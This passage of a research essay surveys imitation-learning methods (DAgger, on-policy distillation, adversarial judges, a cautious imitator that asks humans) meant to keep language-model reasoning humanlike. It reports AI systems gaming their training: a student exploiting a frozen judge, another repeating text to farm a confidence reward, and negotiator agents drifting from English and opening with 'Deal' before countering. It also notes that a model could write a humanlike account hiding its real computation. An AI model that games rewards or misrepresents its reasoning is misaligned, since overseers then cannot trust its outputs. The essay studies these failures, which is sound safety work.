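This scheme is only partly DAgger, because after the switch every new situation comes from the teacher's own steps. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to DAgger. At every turn, a weighted random choice determined whether the student or the teacher acted, but the teacher wrote a label in either case. The student trained on the labels after each of five rounds of 512 tasks. They also tried a version in which the student starts and the teacher finishes. The table gives the share of tasks solved, out of the 466 they could run.

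| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Plain imitation of the teacher | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation (the teacher scores the student's own words) | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The comparison with plain imitation isn't quite even, because the imitator trained on the 684 teacher runs that passed the tests, while the DAgger student could train on up to 512 runs per round that ended in a valid submission. But the amount of data doesn't seem to explain the difference. Li and colleagues also compared the methods at equal numbers of samples on 100 of the tasks. The smaller student reached 26% with DAgger, while with plain imitation it peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

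They also directly measured how closely the student matched the teacher in the student's own situations, using the KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. Under plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 per token to 0.10, then slowly rose to about 0.126 as training continued. Under DAgger, it stayed near 0.10, as the method intends.

During this training, β fell by 0.2 per round but stopped at 0.6, so the teacher was still taking about 60% of the turns at the end. This breaks the condition for DAgger's guarantee. It may still have been sensible, because a weak student acting alone often fails early, and the teacher then labels runs that have no chance of succeeding.

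In both papers the expert is a language model. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder-30B. Lauffer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the larger student and an open 32-billion-parameter model for the smaller one, and mention human experts only as a possible extension. The experiments are good evidence that labels on the student's own states reduce errors. But they are no evidence that the student's reasoning stays human, because a student that stays close to its teacher will reason only as humanly as the teacher does, and here the teacher is a model.

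### What it would cost to ask people

Labeling every step in the solutions to 10,000 problems, at 200 steps per solution, would take two million labels. If a person needed one minute per label, that would be about 33,000 hours of work, or roughly 17 people working full time for a year. A large AI company could easily afford this if one minute per label were realistic.

That time per label may be generous for school arithmetic, but it's far too short for hard problems, judging by *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). People with mathematical training checked 1,860 steps of model-written solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems. The work took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step, including three rounds of review. The annotators had the official solutions and only had to mark each step right or wrong, not write a better one. At 16 minutes each, two million labels would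 take over half a million hours, or roughly 270 working years. A step in such a proof is bigger than a typical line in a chain of thought, so the true figure for hard problems is probably between the two estimates.

Most of those labels would be wasted, because at most prefixes the imitator would have written a good next line by itself. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, had a teacher model check every finished attempt and, if the answer was wrong, correct only the first mistake. The student then continued from the corrected step and was corrected again if it made another mistake, up to five times in all. If human experts did the correcting, this method would save them a lot of time on easy material. If a person reads a line in five seconds and writes two one-minute corrections per problem, 10,000 problems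 take about 3,100 hours instead of 33,000.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) measured such savings on three kinds of agent task, again with model teachers. On command-line coding, three turns of help per student run beat the best result from plain imitation at 83% lower teacher cost. Across the three tasks, two to five turns of help worked nearly as well as letting the teacher finish the run. On the two tasks with automatic checks, having the teacher finish only the failed student runs cost 30% and 42% less than having it finish every run. When the teacher took many steps to finish a run, training on the last of those steps sometimes did slight harm, perhaps because the teacher was also doing badly in those cases.

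If developers use results to decide which human continuations to keep, they reintroduce some selection by outcome, but the success rate limits how much this can distort the human distribution. If half of the continuations succeed and the developers discard the rest, no kind of continuation can become more than twice as common as it was in the people's writing. On one set of harder problems in Lauffer and colleagues' work, only 12% of runs succeeded, so the factor could be as high as about eight.

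People already work in this role, at least for agents that operate computers. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) from ByteDance describes annotators who follow an agent as it works and accept or overrule the thoughts and actions it proposes. ByteDance found the thoughts much harder to collect than the actions. People who were asked to add their reasoning to recordings of what they had done could hardly reconstruct it, so ByteDance had annotators think aloud while they worked. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a method for a similar agent that takes less human effort, in which people supply the clicks and a teacher model writes the reasoning to go with them. That's reasonable if only the clicks matter, but it doesn't help keep the reasoning human, because the reasoning no longer comes from people.

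### People on unfamiliar ground

Even with an unlimited budget, it is unclear what a human label on a strange prefix represents. If no human ever writes the prefix, the human distribution over continuations is undefined there. DAgger gets a label by showing the prefix to someone and asking them to continue it, but that person is in a different position from someone who wrote the prefix themselves.

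Someone who has just written "12 × 17 = 194" believes it. They may notice the problem three lines later, when they get 19.75 seats, and look back for the cause. An annotator who sees the same line from a machine didn't write it and is probably looking for errors, so they write "that should be 204" at once. An imitator that trains on such labels will learn to interrupt itself with corrections, like a teacher marking homework. People could follow these corrections and would endorse them, so the reasoning stays humanlike in those two senses, but it's not clear that a person working alone would have written it.

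The annotator may also know too much. Someone who has the official solution can easily write a next step that points in the right direction but that nothing in the text so far gives a reason to take. A model that copies such steps learns to guess and to present its guesses as inferences. *UI-Mate* used checks to reject reasoning that leaked what the annotation had revealed.

A prefix can also be odd in style. If the learner has written a page of private abbreviations, an annotator can switch to plain English, which doesn't connect well with what came before, or keep using the abbreviations. Research on translation gives some indirect evidence that people keep the style they are given. *Post-editese* (2019) compared translations that people had made from scratch with machine translations that people had corrected, over five translation directions. The corrected texts were simpler and more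 standardized, and they showed more traces of the source language. The parallel is loose, because annotators continue a text rather than correct it. But if they pick up a little of the machine's style, their labels will make that style more common in the next round, and so on. The original human solutions remain in DAgger's dataset and counteract this.

This problem is probably manageable for a decent imitator. Most of its mistakes will resemble mistakes that people make, and any mathematics teacher has seen thousands of slips like 194. Letting annotators write several lines in a row would also help. *HG-DAgger* (2018) assumes that people give better labels when they have uninterrupted control, so in this variant a human watches the learner, takes over when it gets into danger and hands back control when it is safe. A paragraph that somebody writes to rescue a solution is surely closer to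 natural reasoning than 200 separate answers to "what would you put here?"

### An imitator that asks before it errs

If the learner stopped before it wrote something strange, the annotator would rarely face a strange prefix. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that does this and proved how closely it follows the human. It works on one continuous stream of decisions, without separate periods of training and use, and at each step it either acts by itself or asks the human to choose.

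The imitator keeps a collection of candidate models of the human, each with a weight. Whenever the human makes a choice, candidates that gave it a high probability gain weight. The imitator considers only candidates whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of themselves and all the candidates ranked above them, so a smaller α includes more candidates. It takes each possible next step without asking the human, with a probability equal to the lowest that any included candidate gives that step. When the candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human.

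Suppose that the text has reached 19.75 seats, and two serious candidates are left. One puts a 70% probability on rechecking the multiplication and 30% on rounding up to 20. The other puts 40% on rechecking and 60% on rounding up. The imitator then rechecks with probability 40%, rounds up with probability 30%, and asks the human with the remaining 30%. If there's also a third candidate, which is certain that the human would recheck, the imitator never rounds up by itself, and it asks 60% of the time. An ordinary imitator would in effect average the candidates, so it would go on rounding up occasionally for as long as any of them thought it possible. (Cohen's later work on KL penalties turns on this weakness.)

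If the true model of the human is among the serious candidates, the imitator acting alone is never more likely than the human to take a given step. If we include the times the human answers a question, a step is at most 1 + q times as likely as under the human alone, where q is the probability of asking. So the imitator never takes a step that the human would never take. The true model is missing from the serious candidates with probability at most α/w, where w is the true model's initial weight.

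All this would be trivial if the imitator asked about everything. The main theorem rules that out by bounding the expected sum of q³ over all time, where q is the probability of asking. The bound is the number of possible actions times (24/w + 12)/α³. Because it is finite, q must shrink toward zero, though the questions may never stop completely. The number of questions can grow at most with the two-thirds power of the number of steps, so a run eight times as long has a cap on questions only four times as high, which halves the cap on the human's share of the work.

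Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. For each request, the agent decides four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a particular mix over time and leaves when the choices clearly don't fit it. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models and α set at 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked roughly 487 questions per run, and no client left. Most steps involved no request, so this was about 4% of the real decisions.

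With equal starting weights, the theorem's bound on the sum of q³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this example, far too loose to predict the simulation's 487 questions. The protection against disasters is excellent for anything the human would never do. In the travel example, the chance that the imitator ever does such a thing is below one in 100 million. The protection is weaker for things the human would do very rarely, because the small factors of 1 + q multiply over thousands of steps. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event becomes less likely under the imitator as it becomes less likely under the human, but the bound falls extremely slowly, with the cube of a logarithm. People reasoning in words rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, so a chain of thought would mostly get the weaker protection.

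The scheme also makes heavy assumptions:

- A human has to be on call for as long as the system runs, which is awkward if the system writes faster than anyone can read.
- The collection has to include a model that describes the human exactly. To make this plausible, Cohen and colleagues suggest taking every program that runs in a time proportional to its input. Nobody could do the computation.
- The developers have to set α a few orders of magnitude below w without knowing w. In the worst case, the bounds grow as the fourth power of 1/w, so a large collection makes them enormous.
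- For the results about whole sequences of events, the human has to choose in the same way whether the earlier steps were their own or the imitator's. This is the same problem as with the annotator who reads 194 cold. It's milder here, because nearly everything on the page is something the human could have written.

Under those assumptions, this is the clearest theoretical case of one scheme delivering both properties. The imitator's own mistakes don't compound, because it asks the expert when it would otherwise have to guess. Each step of its reasoning stays human, even in unfamiliar situations, where ordinary imitators are weakest. But it can't become more reliable than the person it copies, so a very long chain of thought will still contain many human mistakes, along with any corrections people would have made.

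A practical version could train several networks and ask a person whenever the networks disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which Menda and colleagues did something like this and found the resulting imitator more robust. But the guarantee depends on the truth being among the candidates, and a few networks trained on the same textbooks may share gaps. For example, they might all confidently round 19.75 seats up to 20, and the person would not be asked because the networks agreed.

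## Letting a model stand in for the expert

People are too slow and expensive to label every line a student writes, so most researchers have a model do it. In the DAgger experiments on software agents, the teachers were models that had to write out what they would have done. In on-policy distillation, the teacher only scores the words the student has already written. Adversarial imitation replaces the teacher with a judge trained to tell the student's text from an expert's. Neither of the last two methods requires checking whether the final answer is right, so in principle neither pushes the student toward reasoning that works but that the expert would never write.

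### Scoring the student's own words

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article, describes the usual method. The student writes a solution. The developers then run the teacher once over the finished text to get the probability it would have assigned to each word at that point. Training lowers the student's probability for a word if it was higher than the teacher's and raises it if it was lower.

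Suppose the student has reached 158 ÷ 8 = 19.75 in the hall problem and next writes "So", on its way to "So each class gets 20 seats". The student gave "So" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.05. The penalty for that word is the natural logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.6 / 0.05) ≈ 2.48 nats. If the student had written "But", with a probability of 0.1 from the student and 0.65 from the teacher, the log ratio would have been −1.87, which is a reward of 1.87 nats. If the two models agree on the probability of every other word, the average penalty, weighted by the student's probabilities, is 0.6 × 2.48 − 0.1 × 1.87 ≈ 1.30 nats. This average is the reverse KL divergence at that prefix, and it is zero only when both models give every word the same probability.

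Every word gets its own score here, whereas an outcome reward would give one number for the whole solution, which wouldn't show whether the bad multiplication or the rounding had lowered the score. The scoring also works on unfinished solutions, and it takes little compute because the small student does all the writing.

In the usual version, each word is scored only on the student's disagreement with the teacher at that word. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare this with the reverse KL divergence of the whole text, under which a word's score also includes every disagreement that comes after it. That would be the natural way to penalize a student for words that lead to trouble later. But Thinking Machines found no benefit from counting later words, perhaps because the score of an early word then depends on hundreds of later ones and is mostly noise.

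### Why the student picks up only some of the teacher's habits

Ordinary next-word training also minimizes a KL divergence, but in the forward direction instead of the reverse. Forward KL averages over the words the *expert* would write, and reverse KL over the words the *student* would write. Both reach zero at the same place if the student can match the expert exactly, but their minima differ if it can't.

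Say that on reaching 19.75 seats, the teacher rechecks the multiplication 49% of the time, starts the whole problem again 49% of the time, and writes something muddled in the other 2%. A small student might be able to learn one of these habits cleanly or both of them badly:

| What the student does | Recheck | Start again | Muddle | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns one habit well | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.63 | 1.58 |
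| Learns both habits badly | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Forward KL favors the student that covers both habits, because it heavily penalizes giving a low probability to something the teacher often does. Reverse KL favors the student with one clean habit, because it heavily penalizes writing things the teacher would hardly ever write, such as the muddle, but only lightly penalizes dropping the teacher's other habit.

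That's the better direction to err in for imitation safety, where we hope the system won't do what a person would be very unlikely to do. But it can make the student's reasoning less varied. Even with a perfect model of people, a student trained this way might reason like the same sort of mathematician every time, so a thousand of its solutions would vary much less than the work of a thousand people, even though each one could have come from a person.

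Reverse KL also can't teach the student a word it never tries, because only words that the student writes get a score. This is why Thinking Machines starts with a round of ordinary copying. Switching to forward KL on the student's own text doesn't reliably solve this problem. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried it on a small reasoning model in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*. After about 50 steps, the student's choices became almost random and its mathematics score fell toward zero. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning*, trained students successfully with forward KL after limiting how much it could count at any point.

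### Results and costs

A result in the Qwen3 technical report, from Alibaba's Qwen team, made on-policy distillation popular. After training on a teacher's text, a student model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and used 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation from the same kind of starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

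Thinking Machines tried to replicate this with an 8-billion-parameter student that had already copied solutions to 400,000 problems and scored 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. The company extrapolates that reaching 70% by copying alone would take about two million problems and 9 to 30 times as much computing as distillation, depending on whether the teacher's solutions already exist. It estimates that reinforcement learning takes about as much computing as that larger round of copying.

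The comparison favors distillation because it leaves out the work of producing the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model, which caught up in fewer than 10 steps. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning apparently goes into searching for a good strategy, and distillation skips that search because the teacher has already done it. Distillation doesn't always produce the higher score, either. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model that other developers had trained with outcome rewards averaged 50.2% over six sets of problems, against 45.8% for on-policy distillation from the same starting model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, distillation scored higher, at 31.6% against 26.6%.

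Still, the method reduces the errors that arise when a model continues from its own text. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) rounded models' internal numbers to fewer than three bits each, which made every word slightly wrong and caused the errors to accumulate. After further training on fixed texts, one small model still ended 70% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems in a repetitive loop. Training on its own text reduced this to 17%, close to the unrounded model's 12%, and raised accuracy from 10.4% to 24.2%. However, Chen and colleagues combined the teacher's scores with an outcome reward, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the teacher.

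Fu and colleagues report that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, all Chinese open models, now use on-policy distillation or something close to it.

### When the teacher reads text it would never have written

The scores are only as good as the teacher's probabilities, and the teacher is now the one working from unfamiliar prefixes. In an example from Thinking Machines, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic and gets it wrong because it ignores that the ice melts. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly on its own, gives high penalties to the words that begin each mistaken line of reasoning. It gives almost no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer is entirely predictable from what the student has already written.

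In the hall problem, the slip should get a large and correct penalty, because "12 × 17 =" is an ordinary prefix and a good teacher gives 204 nearly all the probability. Three lines later, the prefix is unusual because it contains the slip, and the teacher may well give "So each class gets 20 seats" a high probability. This suggests that on-policy distillation is better at preventing slips than at teaching recovery from them. That would be a drawback, since the recovery rate matters more than the slip rate in a long text.

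Liu and colleagues found that a teacher model becomes less accurate as it has to continue from longer stretches of a student's reasoning, an effect they call supervision fidelity decay. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin solutions to AIME problems, cut them off at various lengths, and had a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. On their fitted curve, the teacher's accuracy is about 67% when it takes over after 2,000 tokens and 48% after 14,000, and it levels off at 41%. The teacher stayed much more confident when continuing its own text, so length alone doesn't explain the fall.

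More worryingly, on-policy distillation seems to make the effect worse. When they repeated the test with a student trained this way, the curve fell from 66% after 2,000 tokens to 31% after 14,000. This compares only two snapshots, before and after training, but another of their results fits with it. Raising the limit on the student's writing during training from 16,000 tokens to 39,000 lowered its score on the 2026 AIME from 34.2% to 30.0%, even though the teacher had more text to score.

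A lost teacher spreads its probability over many words, so its part of the score is about the same whichever word the student picks. The rest of the score depends only on the student. Liu and colleagues conclude that this reinforces the student's existing habits. The formula seems to imply something slightly different, since a student that matches a flat distribution becomes as undecided as the teacher. Either way, the score no longer indicates which word is right.

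*Backtracking When It Strays* calls the same problem reversed exposure bias, because the teacher, rather than the student, is now the one working from unfamiliar text. Its evidence is weaker than the hand-off experiment, which measures whether the teacher can still reach the right answer. One finding is that the student is consistently more confident than the teacher in the words the student chose. But this is true on average for any two models that differ, because the average gap is the reverse KL divergence, which is never negative. Another finding is that the teacher's predictions on its own text and on the student's text grow further apart as the texts get longer. That could also happen if both texts were correct solutions that took different routes.

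The effect should be strongest on problems the student usually gets wrong. *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this case. From 8,000 problems, they kept the roughly one thousand that a 1.7-billion-parameter student couldn't solve reliably, and trained the student on most of those with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The KL divergence, which the training was meant to reduce, fell throughout, but accuracy on competition mathematics went down in all eight configurations they counted. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, all eight would have moved in the same direction only once in 128 times.

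The size of the damage is much less certain. Three runs of one configuration changed the score on AIME 2024 by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 percentage points, and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7% when it was retested. The eight also include variants that aren't plain on-policy distillation, such as copying reference solutions. The same software improved a weaker student on easy word problems, from 43.6% to 48.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the teacher corrects the student when most of the prefix is sound and otherwise helps it continue its mistake. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

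### Three repairs

Liu and colleagues try to keep the student to text on which the teacher can still give useful guidance. At points where the student is undecided, about one word in ten, they take the student's eight most likely next words and check how confident the teacher would be about the word after each. The student gets an extra reward for choosing a word that leaves the teacher more confident than the alternatives do. The average score of the 7-billion-parameter student rose from 45.8% to 48.4%, and the gains were largest when training used long texts. But the reward is easy to exploit. When they gave it ten times the weight, the student began to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

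*Backtracking When It Strays* scores each line the student writes by the average probability the teacher gives to its words. When a score falls below a threshold, the method goes back to the last good line, just before the sharpest drop in score, and has the teacher continue from there. The threshold is lower where the teacher spreads its probability over many continuations, so a merely unusual line can pass. The training text consists of the student's flawed lines, a word such as "However", and the teacher's continuation.

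In the hall problem, the student would learn to write everything up to and including the 19.75 seats, then "However, 12 × 17 = 204", and continue from there. This teaches the student to recover from a state it really reaches, with advice from a teacher that never had to read the bad lines. Because the teacher didn't read them, the text doesn't explain what went wrong, whereas a person who found the mistake would probably mention the missing ten.

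With a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, this method averaged 66.6 on a range of mathematics scores. The best alternative, in which the teacher overrode doubtful text as soon as it appeared, averaged 59.4. When the teacher stepped in without going back, the student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 34.2% to 30.8%. However, in a comparison using smaller models, the full method scored about the same as a good version of on-policy distillation.

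The remaining fix is to tell the teacher more. In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees a reference solution. A teacher that has just read 12 × 17 = 204 is unlikely to be misled when the student writes 194. Han and colleagues varied how much of the solution the teacher saw. The best fixed amount was half the reasoning plus the final answer, or the answer alone on the hardest problems. The more the teacher saw, the further its predictions moved from what the student would have written. Human annotators who have the official solution face the same problem. Han and colleagues trained a small controller to adjust how much the teacher saw during training, which improved scores by one to two points.

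### A teacher that models people

Suppose the teacher is a model of human reasoning, as imitation safety would require. It has to be a better model than the student. If the two are identical, the KL divergence is zero from the start and the student learns nothing. A much larger network trained only on human text would make fewer mistakes of its own and could pass some of that accuracy on to the student.

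But such a teacher has the same problem with 19.75 seats as the student, because it also had few human examples of that state to learn from. Even a good model of people may give "So each class gets 20 seats" as the next step. If a published solution contains an uncorrected 194, its author probably never noticed the error, so it is reasonable to predict that the author carried on. A human annotator can redo the multiplication, but a model of humans predicts what the writer of the page would do next, and the uncorrected error is evidence that the writer is careless. The teacher's advice is therefore least reliable after a mistake, when the student most needs it.

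The teacher's uncertainty could still show when a person is needed. Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator asks a person when its candidate models disagree, and developers could similarly call in a person wherever the teacher's probabilities are spread across many options. This would catch cases where the teacher is uncertain, but not cases where it confidently continues the mistake. With this kind of teacher, the confidence reward of Liu and colleagues would instead steer the student toward text after which people behave predictably, which is presumably text that people often write.

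In practice, hardly anyone uses a teacher like this. Outcome rewards had already shaped most of the teachers in these experiments, directly or through an earlier teacher. The Qwen3 models went through extensive reinforcement learning, and in the experiment with the quick copy, Thinking Machines itself trained the teacher by rewarding right answers. The copy matched the teacher's score, and its KL divergence from the teacher fell nearly to zero, so it had also taken over the teacher's whole way of writing, including any habits the teacher had picked up from the reward. In a further test, the student practiced on a single problem 5,120 times and still came close to the teacher's AIME score, so it must have learned mostly a way of working rather than a stock of answers.

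On-policy distillation therefore preserves its teacher's style, and it preserves the human distribution only if the teacher has it. It might also be able to restore that distribution in a model that has lost it. Thinking Machines trained a chat model on internal company documents, and its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the original model brought the score back to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge. One could try the same with a reasoning model that has drifted, using an imitator from before the reward training as the teacher. But we don't know whether this would restore the humanlike manner without undoing the improvement in reasoning, since both are part of how the model reasons.

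### A judge instead of a teacher

A human expert, or a model behind a paid service, usually provides text but no probabilities. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed how to train a learner on its own behavior using only recordings of the expert. They add a second network, the judge, which estimates the probability D that a given pair of situation and action came from the learner. A survey, *Imitation Learning* (2021), describes the training loop. The learner acts, and its steps are pooled with the expert's. The judge is then updated to better tell them apart, by raising the average of log D over the learner's steps plus the average of log(1 − D) over the expert's. Next, a round of reinforcement learning trains the learner to lower log D, and the loop repeats.

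The best possible judge sets D to the learner's share of the cases. Suppose the learner arrives at a fractional number of seats and rounds it up in one solution out of 100, while people do so in one out of 10,000. D is then 0.01 ÷ 0.0101, or 99%, and the learner's penalty is log 0.99, about −0.01. At an ordinary step, which people and the learner reach equally often, D is 50% and the penalty is log 0.5, about −0.69. The penalty is therefore 0.68 higher at the step people rarely reach, and reinforcement learning assigns that difference to the earlier steps that led there.

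This avoids the weakness of on-policy distillation, because nobody has to know what a person would write after 19.75 seats. The judge only has to learn that people seldom get there. If the learner does get there, it can reduce its penalty by returning to text that looks normal. In theory, training is finished when the judge can do no better than 50% anywhere. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, describes the learner's behavior at that point as no longer distinguishable from the expert's.

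*SequenceMatch* (2023) applies the idea to language models without a separate judge. It treats writing as imitation learning and minimizes a difference between the sequences the model generates and those in the data, including a penalty for generated sequences unlike anything in the data. It also adds a backspace to the vocabulary, so if the model has written 194 and the text now looks wrong, it can delete the number and write another. *SequenceMatch* reports better results than ordinary next-word training on both general text and arithmetic.

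A backspace is a fairly humanlike way for the model to remove a slip from the prefix, but it works best when the model notices the slip at once. If the model noticed only on reaching 19.75 seats, it would have to delete three lines to get back to the cause. The finished text would also show no sign of the error, so a reader who wants to know how the model works would need both the text and the record of deletions.

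### Learning to reason from demonstrations

Two papers from late 2025 made adversarial training work with modern language models. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5-Chat as the expert and its answers to 200,000 user prompts as the demonstrations. A judge learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the student's, and the student's reward is the score the judge gives its answer. When GPT-4o graded the results, a 14-billion-parameter student improved from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 for plain copying and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat itself.

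The student trained only to copy GPT-5-Chat shared more short runs of words with it than the adversarial student did, but got lower grades. So copying seems to teach phrasing, and the judge rewards something more general. In a toy example, the adversarial student learned the parts of the expert's behavior that it could reproduce, much as a student trained with reverse KL would.

The judge has to keep learning. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student began exploiting a weakness in it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the expert's. When the judge continued to train, they saw nothing like this over thousands of steps. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) accepts that using a judge avoids consulting the teacher repeatedly, but argues that the new weak point is how developers turn the judge's scores into a training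 signal.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applied the approach to reasoning. One model is both student and judge. As the student, it reasons at length and gives an answer. As the judge, it receives that answer and an expert's in random order, and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The table shows the share of problems solved in two tests: Countdown, where the model combines four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems.

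| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert's answers | 40.7% | 42.3% |
| Learning to pass the judge | 54.4% | 57.5% |
| Outcome reward | 57.7% | 66.2% |

The student also learned to correct itself. On Countdown, it would propose a combination, note that the result was "too high", and try another. The student trained by copying never did this. With up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, the self-correcting student solved 61.3% of the problems. The method also works on tasks with no right answer to check, such as poetry. GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter student's poem to the expert's 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the student trained by copying.

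But the judge is given only the answers, not the chain of thought. In mathematics, correctness is the surest sign that an answer came from an expert, so the judge works much like an outcome reward and, like one, doesn't constrain the reasoning. Only a penalty for moving away from the starting model does that. The samples that Cai and colleagues print are easy to follow, but not because of the judge. The Countdown demonstrations also came from GPT-5 rather than from human experts.

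### Does passing the judge mean reasoning as people do?

It could only mean that if the judge reads the reasoning and compares it with human reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out to learn a reward for reasoning from demonstrations, so getting a judge to read the reasoning looks achievable. Comparing it with human reasoning is harder, because people mostly don't write down how they think. ByteDance had to ask its annotators to think aloud to get such data.

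A student can also pass because of something its particular judge fails to detect. Cai and colleagues found that their student cycled through a fixed set of tricks, returning to an old one once the judge no longer detected it. They now keep every past answer and use these answers for half of the judge's training. Without them, their smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. Passing can prove only as much as the judge can detect, and a judge about as capable as the student will probably miss a good deal.

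Even a perfect judge gives limited assurance, because its accuracy is an average. Suppose that 99% of a model's texts follow the human distribution exactly and the other 1% are plans that no person would ever write. The best possible judge, shown equal numbers of human and model texts, would be right 50.5% of the time. The model would appear to pass, since that is barely better than chance, even though one such plan in a hundred is a disaster for imitation safety. The judge would recognize each of those plans, so developers should look at its most confident verdicts as well as its average accuracy. No judge of text can tell whether the text reflects the computation behind it, so a model that worked out the answer in some other way and then wrote a humanlike account of it would also pass.

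Another problem is that a perfect judge would detect a student that never makes mistakes, so the student would have to make mistakes as often as people do to pass. Such a judge would also train Christiano's block-stacking robot to knock the blocks over, and it would give a model a lower score for checking its arithmetic more often than people do.

Developers can avoid rewarding slips by showing the judge only polished human solutions. But those contain no false starts, so the judge can recognize the student's work by its visible corrections. A student that had written 194 instead of 204 would then do best to switch to 204 in a later line without comment.

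## Dialogue agents whose language drifted, 2017 to 2020

On-policy distillation and adversarial imitation both compare the student's text with text from another source. Training by outcome reward alone drops that comparison. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers saw how this can cause language to drift in networks that learned English from people and then practiced a task together for a reward. The networks were tiny by present standards (the translators below had one layer of 256 units), so the results don't show how far a modern model will drift. But the networks were simple enough for researchers to see how the drift happens.

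### Facebook's negotiators

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations between people. Two players see the same few books, hats and balls, and each has private point values for them that add up to 10. They chat, then each separately records who gets what. If they reach no deal, or their records conflict, both score zero.

A network that imitated these conversations wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers therefore had two copies negotiate with each other and used the points a copy scored as an outcome reward.

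When both copies learned, their English became garbled and repetitive. Language Log's 2017 post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* reprints an exchange in which one agent offers "i can i i everything else" and the other keeps sending variants of the post's title. Such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested that repetition could be a way of counting, so that saying "the" five times might mean five copies of an item. That's plausible, but the second agent in the printed exchange sends nearly the same message six times, which makes any translation hard to check.

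Lewis and colleagues used two remedies for drift. They trained only one agent and kept its partner fixed as the original imitator, so a new code wouldn't work between them. They also made one update on human dialogues after every four updates from the reward. The learner's perplexity on human messages then rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and some of that rise may reflect different bargaining rather than worse English.

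The table gives average points, counting failed negotiations as zero. An agent with lookahead simulates how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages and sends the most promising one.

| Agent | Score against the imitator (agent : partner) | Score against people (agent : partner) | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 : 5.5 | 4.7 : 5.8 | 76.5% |
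| Reward training | 7.1 : 4.2 | 4.3 : 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Lookahead | 7.3 : 5.1 | 5.2 : 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training and lookahead | 8.3 : 4.2 | 4.6 : 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reward training helped a lot against the imitator, but much less against people. The last agent outscored its human partners but averaged no more points than the plain imitator, because so many people left without a deal. It had learned to repeat the same demand every turn, which works on an imitator that gives in easily.

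The agent also tended to open with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest it had learned that these words make an offer more likely to be accepted, because in the human data they usually come at the end of a conversation, when the partner rarely bargains further. So even with both remedies in place, the agent used ordinary English words without part of their usual meaning.

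### The shutdown that didn't happen

In the summer of 2017, newspapers ran alarmist stories about the garbled exchanges. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) quotes the *Telegraph*'s headline, "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". Many reports suggested that the company had shut the agents down out of fear.

Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that "there was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they stopped the runs in which the agents' English had decayed and changed the training. Facebook's announcement in June, weeks before the scare, had already mentioned that updating both agents led them away from human language.

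### English as a go-between

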